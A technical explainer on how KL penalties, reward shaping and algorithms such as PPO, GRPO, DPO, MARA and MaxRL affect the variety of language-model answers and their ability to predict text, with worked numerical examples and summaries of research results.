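At β = 0.2, the target succeeds 97 percent of the time for the example, but only 13 percent of the time for a harder prompt that the reference model gets right once in a thousand attempts. Dymetman suggests choosing a success rate and working out β from it. By his calculation, a 90 percent success rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds a tenth of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. At β = 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the target is practically the conditioned distribution for any prompt the model could ever solve by sampling.

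Many developers leave out the penalty when they use verifiers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, following other recent work, and Dymetman reports that some researchers consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the objective has no unique target, so the share each correct answer receives depends on the starting model and the training algorithm.

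A small positive β can also fail if the model cannot represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. His policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2 it puts 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token, while the conditioned distribution gives the other six accepted sequences about 49 percent. At β = 0.1 the policy gives 000 alone 97 percent.

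The restriction on the policy explains the first of these steps better than the second. A policy that can pick any first token and then copies it twice always passes. With suitable probabilities for the first token, it is also closer to the reference model than a policy that only produces 000. It therefore has a higher penalised score at every β, so the final collapse onto one sequence must come from the training procedure. Dymetman presents his general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Large language models can represent far more distributions than this policy can, though he cites proofs that they cannot match some conditioned distributions.

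### Forward and reverse divergence

The penalty in the objective above is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀). The forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's completions instead of the policy's. Textbooks describe minimising the reverse divergence as mode-seeking, because the fitted distribution can miss some regions of the target, and minimising the forward divergence as mass-covering, because it penalises those omissions. This suggests that a forward penalty would preserve variety in the policy's completions.

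GX-Chen and colleagues show that the intuition doesn't carry over. A forward penalty leads to a different target, proportional to π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is greater than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Two completions with equal rewards again keep their original ratio of probabilities, so rare correct answers don't become more likely relative to common correct ones.

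When rewards are unequal, the forward penalty can preserve variety by keeping bad answers at the expense of good alternatives. In the four-answer example, a forward penalty with β = 0.1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.017, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.953, for an average reward of 2.91. A reverse penalty with β = 0.287 reaches the same average with probabilities of 0.00, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.91. The forward penalty leaves more probability on the worst answer, A, and less on the second-best, C.

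Maximising reward with a reverse penalty minimises the reverse divergence from the policy to π\*. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to minimising the divergence in this direction. They explicitly target the distribution conditioned on success and train towards it with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse. In their experiments on proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, models trained with divergences near the forward end solved the most problems when given many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse direction.

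GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target whichever direction of the divergence training minimizes, so they look for the problem in the target. Both explanations can be true. A narrow target produces a narrow model no matter how well training works, and when a model can't match a broad target, the direction of the divergence determines which part of the target it misses.

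### Changing the target

Since the ratio formula shows when two completions will be equally probable, GX-Chen and colleagues use it to design a reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good completion. Among the good completions in a batch of samples, it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good completion y with:

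r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

Good completions that are rarer under the reference model get larger bonuses. In the target, the bonus cancels π₀(y), so every good completion has the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β). Completions below the threshold keep their rewards. With the pass-or-fail rewards above and β = 0.1, C is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the reward for D rises to 1.11. This changes the target from 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D to 0.50 each.

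MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold and aims to give each passing text the same probability, even if many of them express the same idea. If a hundred phrasings of one proof pass and only one phrasing of another does, the first proof gets a hundred times the probability of the second. An oddly worded text that the judge accepts by mistake would also have the same target probability as the most natural correct answer.

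In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either answer if the format was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. This result supports MARA more clearly than it supports the diagnosis, because the target under the ordinary KL penalty keeps the original model's ratio between 1 and 2. A run that stops giving one of them has therefore probably gone beyond its target, and a run that settles on 2 has settled on the answer its target makes less likely.

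They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then tested it on creative prompts with a different reward model and ten answers per prompt. GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms, and the last two rows add MARA with each direction of penalty:

| Model | Reward in training | Reward on test prompts | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
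| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. The forward version of MARA is therefore fairly clearly better than RLOO, but the reverse version's gain in distinct answers is small enough to be noise. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.220 for the original model and lower for every trained model. It was lowest, at 0.186, for the reverse version of MARA.

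The third experiment used models that generate molecules for drug discovery, with a limit of 10,000 evaluations. In the main comparison, MARA found between 4 and 12 percent more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established method. On the harder of two tasks and at the stricter threshold, for example, MARA found 1,235 and REINVENT found 1,098. But with a different setting, REINVENT found 1,488 on that task, more than MARA did with any of the three settings tried. The two methods' molecules were about equally varied in structure.

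*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different correction, dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This leads to probabilities proportional to reward, which for A, B, C and D would be 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, so developers can use it solely to keep the policy near the reference model.

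### What counts as preserving variety

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same tilted distribution as Korbak and colleagues and also treat penalised reinforcement learning as a way of matching it. They don't dispute Korbak and colleagues' mathematics. The penalty preserves variety compared with having no penalty, but the target is often narrow when β is small and rewards are unequal.

The papers do conflict over how probable equally good answers should be. Korbak and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never curse. They propose a target that removes every text containing a curse and keeps the rest in their original proportions, and they don't consider this degenerate. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward completions have high probability, so by their definition the same target isn't multimodal when some acceptable answers are rare.

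Which standard is better depends on whether the original proportions carry information. In the earlier "a cup of" example, a judge might accept both "tea" and "coffee". Conditioning on acceptance keeps their proportions at 70 to 30, which is right if the model should predict the text. MARA would aim for 50 to 50. For a request to choose 1 or 2 at random, the even split is correct and the original model's preference for 1 is an error. In a search for proofs or drugs, a rare solution may be more valuable than another copy of a common one, and the original proportions may reflect only how often people have written down each kind.

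## How do training algorithms put the preference into the model's weights?

A target distribution assigns a probability to every whole answer, but developers can't set those probabilities directly. They adjust the model's weights in small steps, using a limited number of sampled answers. Most current practice uses fine-tuning on selected answers, PPO, GRPO or DPO. In all four methods, each step puts a multiplier on each token, which raises the token's log-probability in its context if positive and lowers it if negative. We can therefore compare the methods by their multipliers.

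### Fine-tuning on selected answers

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in SFT, with each token's term multiplied by 1 if its answer was selected and by 0 if it was rejected. Rejected answers become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

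Expert iteration samples from the latest model in each round, so the selection compounds. Suppose each round keeps the best of four samples and fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of the kept samples exactly. If F(y) is the probability that a sample from the starting model scores no higher than y, the first round changes it to F(y)⁴ and the second to F(y)¹⁶. Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the same distribution as best-of-16, and three give the same as best-of-64. In the four-answer example, A, B, C and D have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probability of D rises from 0.05 to 0.19, 0.56 and 0.96 over the three rounds.

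With a verifier, developers can keep every correct sample instead of a single winner. An exact first round of training would give the base model's distribution conditioned on success, and a second round would change nothing because every sample would already be correct. But real training uses a finite number of samples. If C and D are the correct answers, about half of all sets of eight samples from the base model contain C but not D. Fine-tuning on C alone tends to lower the probability of D as well as that of A and B.

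### A reward model and PPO

In the original form of RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons. Lambert describes the usual design, a language model with an extra output layer that computes one number from the model's internal state at the last token. The loss for each comparison is minus the log of the probability that the reward model gives to the judge's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

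This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a statistical model of preferences. It is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. The gradient that widens the gap has size 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.05 for a pair that the reward model already orders correctly by three points and 0.95 for a pair that it orders wrongly by three. Developers usually train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger gap when judges had expressed a stronger preference, but it dropped this margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

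The language model then has to increase its average reward. The gradient of that average for one prompt is:

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

This follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling answers and multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward doesn't change the average, because Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. But a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

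Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) computes a separate advantage for each token. It trains a value model, usually a copy of a language model, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model scores it at the end. For each token, the program subtracts from the reward β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. These deductions add up to an estimate of the KL penalty. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the value model's prediction.

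Lambert illustrates this with an answer whose final reward is 0.73. The value model's predictions over six tokens are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Subtracting each from the reward gives advantages of 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. The early tokens, written when the outcome was still uncertain, have the largest multipliers.

Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of answers. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that wrote the batch, so PPO corrects for the mismatch with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises:

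min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability is more than 20 percent above its old value, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability is more than 20 percent below its old value. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping does not reduce the update that corrects it.

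### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. Every token of an answer has the same advantage, so a calculation error in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that fixed it.

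| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong provides no signal. This happens in less than 1 percent of groups when the model's success rate on the prompt is 50 percent, in 10 percent of groups when it is 25 percent, and in 92 percent of groups when it is 1 percent.

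Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, skips this division, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert shows that these advantages differ only by a constant factor from those of RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others. With eight answers, the factor is 8/7, so RLOO's advantages are +0.86 and −0.29. Lambert cautions that removing the standard deviation also reduces the influence of hard prompts on which only one answer succeeds, and that such prompts may be especially useful.

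Answer length also affects the multipliers. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so if a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's multiplier is −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. A long wrong answer therefore loses less probability per token than a short one. Another recipe, DAPO, avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO avoids it by dividing by a fixed maximum length.

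The original GRPO also includes a KL penalty, but adds it as a separate term in the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty, whereas training against a reward model more often keeps a fixed one.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the tilted distribution π\*:

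r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown term β log Z cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy being trained, π, gives a margin m and a loss:

m = β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(m)

The policy's own probabilities thus take the place of a reward model. When we compare D with A in the four-answer example at β = 1, the tilted distribution gives m = 3, which equals the gap between their rewards.

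The training program doesn't need to sample from the current policy. Each token's multiplier is β(1 − σ(m)) in the chosen answer and −β(1 − σ(m)) in the rejected one. These multipliers start at +β/2 and −β/2, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrink to about a tenth of that size by the time m reaches 3.

The derivation assumes that the comparisons show how often people prefer each answer. If there are many comparisons and D beats A in 95 percent of them, the loss is lowest at a margin of 3. But if the data contain only one comparison and D won it, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so β no longer sets a finite stopping point.

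DPO's loss also depends only on the margin, which can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training on D against A lowers D from 0.05 to 0.04 and A from 0.50 to 0.02. The margin at β = 1 is log 0.8 − log 0.04, which is 3.00, so the loss is as low as it is for the tilted distribution. The other 94 percent of the probability is now on B and C, which were not part of the comparison. PPO and GRPO would then sample B and C and score them, but DPO trains on fixed data, which can't correct the shift in this way.

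### Why equally good answers drift apart

An ideal update towards the conditioned distribution would keep correct answers in their original proportions to one another. Gradient ascent on the average reward does not preserve these proportions, even with perfect information about every answer.

To see this, give each answer its own adjustable number, or logit, z, and let the policy be the softmax of the logits, which makes each probability proportional to exp(z). The gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit is:

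p(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

Suppose the verifier gives C and D a reward of 1 and A and B a reward of 0, so the average reward starts at 0.20. The logit of C rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and that of D at 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. C and D are equally correct, but C's logit rises three times as fast because the policy samples C three times as often. The ratio of C's probability to D's therefore grows, which further increases the difference in speed.

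Following this gradient in very small steps gives:

| Success rate | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Entropy if proportions had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

In the last column, we assume that C and D stay at a ratio of three to one and that A and B also keep their original ratio. Under gradient ascent, D's probability first rises because the wrong answers lose probability, but then falls below its starting value. At a success rate of 99 percent, D makes up less than 1 percent of the correct answers, down from 25 percent.

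In a real model, answers don't have independent logits. Two proofs that share a first step share the tokens of that step, so an update that makes one proof more likely also makes the other more likely. The calculation shows a bias in the gradient, but not how large that bias is in a language model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu derive the general equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. For two outcomes i and j with advantages a:

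d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably collapses the model onto a small set of outcomes, even with perfect exploration, but the equation supports this only when some answers are wrong. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so common correct answers gain on rarer ones only while wrong answers still have some probability. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, so the equation changes too, although they write that it doesn't. The advantage must then include −β log(p/π₀), which grows more negative as an answer's probability rises above its reference value. With the penalty, exact gradient ascent stops at the tilted distribution.

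*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post by Turner and Einhorn, focuses on the size of the update. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline starts at zero and then equals the latest reward. Sampling "wedding" gives an advantage (reward minus baseline) of 1 and raises its probability from 50 to 73 percent. Sampling "party" then gives an advantage of −0.5, which raises "wedding" to 82 percent. A second "party" leaves the probabilities unchanged. The baseline is now 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and reaches 88 percent. The cycle can repeat without limit, pushing "wedding" toward 100 percent even though its reward is only 0.5 higher.

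They propose comparing each reward with the predicted reward for the word actually chosen. The updates stop once the predictions are accurate, which leaves the probability of "wedding" at about 62 percent. In a small experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way kept mixed strategies, but the results varied between trials, and the models may have been moving toward choosing every action equally often regardless of reward. One commenter on the post attributed the endless updates to the crude baseline. Another pointed out that collapse is sometimes desirable, since a warehouse robot should never choose to injure a coworker. Turner now thinks RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote the post.

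### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides an outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the factor p that makes the probabilities of common answers change faster. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates the probability from the outcome's share of the group and sets a minimum for that estimate, so that a rare outcome can't produce a very large reward.

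In a group of eight answers, three are copies of correct answer C, one is correct answer D and four are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so C receives three times as much total reinforcement as D. With scaling, the reward is 1/(3/8) = 2.67 for each C and 1/(1/8) = 8 for D. After normalisation, the advantages are +0.26 for each C, +2.32 for D and −0.77 for each wrong answer, so D receives three times as much total reinforcement as C.

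Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers and a complete list of them. They measured what share of the list samples from the trained model covered:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures consistent with a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules consistent with genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

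These are averages over five runs that varied little, so the improvement is clear on this kind of task. In a simpler test, two squares on a grid gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both squares early in training but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

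The method works best when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. In a group of eight essays, all the texts differ, so each has an estimated probability of 1/8. Scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, but the normalisation cancels this. The results also vary erratically with the settings. On the causal task, with a minimum probability of 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave coverage of 43.9, 25.6 and 42.2 percent. Sinha and colleagues say the method doesn't carry over directly to algorithms with a learned value model, such as PPO.

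### How sampling noise reduces entropy

The drift calculations so far all use the average gradient, but real updates are computed from samples, which makes them noisy. Huang and colleagues, whose distribution-matching account appeared earlier, argue that this noise itself reduces variety over many updates.

Suppose a model gives two equally good answers with a probability of 0.5 each, and a noisy update is equally likely to move the first answer's probability to 0.6 or 0.4. The average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.67 either way. From 0.6, the next update leads to 0.7 or 0.5, with an average entropy of 0.65. A single update can raise the entropy, but on average the entropy falls, even though both answers earn the same reward.

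Huang and colleagues study this with iterative self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, each with a reward of 1. The expected gradient is zero, so the expected weights after each step equal the current weights. They prove that if entropy is a concave function of the weights along every possible update, meaning its curve bends downwards, then expected entropy can't increase. The proof is a form of Jensen's inequality, by which random movement around a point on such a curve lowers the average height.

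That condition doesn't always hold. With two answers and one adjustable logit, entropy is concave only until the more likely answer's probability reaches about 82 percent. The theorem therefore applies better to the early loss of variety than to the final stages of collapse.

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the GSM8K problems showed the predicted decline. Huang and colleagues also reversed the sign, giving every sample a reward of −1. This penalizes common answers most, which should spread the probability out. Entropy rose in many steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases, as the theorem predicts.

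For reinforcement learning with real rewards, they offer experimental evidence instead of a proof. The models they trained with a baseline lost less entropy than those they trained without one, although both reached similar reward on the training problems. This fits their explanation, because a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient. But a baseline also changes which samples have positive and negative multipliers, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

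When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to pick 1 or 2 at random, some runs settled on 2, the answer that their target made less likely. The shape of the target can't explain those runs, but noise can, because random movement that reinforces itself would produce them.

### Clipping and rare tokens

Several studies from 2025 and 2026, which Huang and colleagues cite, trace part of the loss of entropy to PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. Because the limit is a ratio, it leaves rare tokens much less room to grow. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72 before it stops contributing to the update, a gain of 0.12. A token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, a gain of 0.002. If growth ended exactly at the limit in each batch, the rare token would need 22 batches to reach a probability of 0.50.

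Lambert describes the same problem in reasoning models, where a rare token may begin a useful step. DAPO raises only the upper limit, which lets the probabilities of such tokens rise faster without letting those of tokens with negative advantages fall faster. CISPO applies the limit to the ratio that multiplies the gradient, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to the update, but with a capped multiplier.

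A third algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, their geometric mean is 1.11. With a limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, PPO would drop the first token, while GSPO would keep all three. Lambert notes that developers of very large models designed both CISPO and GSPO, partly because token ratios are numerically unstable at that scale, and that the benefits are less clear in small academic experiments.

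Clipping can't be the whole explanation for falling entropy. In the self-distillation experiments, noise alone lowered entropy, and entropy also falls in the softmax calculation, which doesn't include clipping.

### Entropy that falls because accuracy rises

A fall in entropy doesn't always mean that correct answers have become less varied. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate s, Huang and colleagues split the entropy into three parts:

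H = h(s) + s · H(correct answers) + (1 − s) · H(wrong answers)

Here h(s) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail result. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of wrong answers was usually several times that of correct ones, because there are more ways to be wrong. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones therefore lowers the total entropy, even if the relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change. Huang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why earlier studies found a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and entropy during training.

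The last column of the softmax table shows this effect. Entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.62 nats as the success rate reaches 99 percent, even though the ratio of C to D stays at three to one. Under gradient ascent it falls to 0.11, almost entirely because D is lost as well. A developer who monitors only total entropy can't tell whether a drop comes from the higher success rate or from the loss of an answer like D.

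### MaxRL

If an ideal update keeps C and D in the same proportions, the distribution conditioned on success stays the same while the policy moves towards it. Huang and colleagues show that the forward KL divergence from this conditioned distribution to the policy is −log s, where s is the success rate. Minimising the average divergence therefore maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, which is the objective of MaxRL, a method from early 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximises the average success rate.

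For a single prompt, both objectives push in the same direction. They differ in how strongly they push on each prompt. The gradient of log s is the gradient of s divided by s, so MaxRL gives a prompt with a 1 percent success rate 100 times the weight that ordinary reinforcement learning does. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a related effect, and in large groups its weight is 1/√(s(1 − s)):

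| Success rate | Average reward | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates, whereas MaxRL gives it only to the hard ones. A practical version of MaxRL limits the weight to [1 − (1 − s)ᴷ]/s, where s is the success rate on the prompt and K is a whole number the developer chooses. The numerator is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples succeeds. With K = 8, the weight at a success rate of 1 percent is 7.7 instead of 100.

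MaxRL has a reputation for preserving variety better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't change the direction of the gradient for any one prompt, so it can't by itself stop C's probability from growing faster than D's in the softmax example. Any benefit must come from giving less weight to prompts the model already solves, where further training adds little accuracy and keeps reducing the variety of answers.

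### A penalty on the mix of correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including a higher success rate. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which applies only to correct answers and measures how far the mix of those answers has moved from the reference model's. For each correct sample, the program computes the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It then subtracts the average of these logs over the correct samples for that prompt and penalises the remainder.

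Suppose training has raised the probability of C from 0.15 to 0.60 and that of D from 0.05 to 0.12, and the group contains one of each. The log ratios are log 4 = 1.39 and log 2.4 = 0.88, which average 1.13. At β = 1, the conditional penalty lowers the reward of C by 0.26 and raises the reward of D by the same amount, which pushes them back towards their original ratio of three to one. An ordinary penalty would deduct 1.39 from C and 0.88 from D, opposing both gains. If both answers had become four times as likely, the conditional penalty would be zero. It is also zero whenever a group contains fewer than two correct answers, so it gives no protection on the hardest prompts.

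Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on the MATH problems, using each kind of penalty. A conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3 and reached higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. Models trained with no penalty were the most accurate on problems similar to the training set but did very badly on a much harder set. The main comparison used one random seed and one small model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

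Using the conditional penalty assumes that the reference model's proportions are worth keeping. The penalty would keep D at a quarter of the correct answers, whereas inverse probability scaling would move C and D towards equal shares.

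## Is the tuned model still a predictor of text?

A tuned model still gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can feed it ordinary documents and check how well those probabilities match what people wrote. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model samples, so it doesn't train for that match. So far, researchers have found that it makes these predictions worse in some settings and changes them surprisingly little in others. They also disagree about what a tuned model's probabilities mean.

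### A test on human text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reported an early systematic test. It compared the perplexity of base models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo, with that of chat models built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

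Researchers compared the perplexity of base and tuned models on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining material, drawn from Wikipedia, a broad web crawl and scientific papers. Two contained news stories and papers published after the models were built. One contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than the base models they came from, even on the conversations, which resemble the text that developers use for tuning. Human-approved answers vary in style and opinion, and a model that has learned to give its highest-scoring answer can assign most of them a low probability.

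Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, and the tuned models still predicted worse. If tuning had changed the predictor only superficially, this extra training might have closed the gap. Li and colleagues conclude cautiously that recovering the lost ability is at least not trivial. We can't tell from this comparison how much more training a full recovery would take.

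Higher perplexity could also come from overconfidence alone, with the candidate tokens still in the right order. To check, Li and colleagues counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. They used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the model has to supply the last word:

| Llama 2 model | Right word ranked first | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
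| 7B tuned | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B tuned | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The order in which the model ranked possible words had also changed. The larger tuned model ranked the right word first almost as often as its base model did, but when it missed, it ranked the right word lower than the base model did.

All the tuned models had also been through SFT, and Li and colleagues did not test any model after SFT alone. Their results therefore reflect post-training as a whole, and we can't determine from them how much of the loss came from selection.

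### Confidence on the model's own text

The tuned models assigned their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text. The base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On human text, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. Their extreme confidence therefore appears mainly when they continue their own text.

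A difference of this size per token compounds over a passage. If every token in a 50-token passage had a probability of 0.9, the model would reproduce the passage about once in 190 samples, compared with about once in 56 million if every token had a probability of 0.7.

Li and colleagues found repetition of this kind when they sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 percent of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a 25-token phrase, about the length of a sentence. The base model repeated itself much less, even with sampling settings chosen to give both models a similar variety of short phrases. The tuned model's answers varied mostly in the text between long passages that recurred word for word, usually in the same order.

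Li and colleagues call these stretches anchor spans and suggest that the model uses them as an outline. They argue that a model must be able to predict what it will write later to produce a long coherent answer, whereas a predictor of documents must preserve the full uncertainty of real documents. A model of fixed capacity would then have to trade one ability against the other. As further evidence, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state, and it worked better on the tuned model's text than on the base model's. But predictable text makes this task easier whether or not the model plans, as they acknowledge.

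The argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is also weaker than the measurements. A base model is confident when it continues a multiplication table and uncertain when it continues a novel, because the context indicates which kind of text to expect. In principle, a tuned model could also be confident in its own answers and well calibrated when predicting newspaper text. The models Li and colleagues tested did not achieve this, but that doesn't prove that no model can.

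### Forgetting less than supervised training

If a model predicts text less well after tuning, that looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages older abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained dozens of copies on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their old scores on these benchmarks as their accuracy on the new task rose. The SFT models reached similar accuracy only with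 large drops in their benchmark scores, especially after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues first showed this with a small image network that could name any digit of the same parity as the one shown. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, much as many wordings of an answer can be. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 percent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

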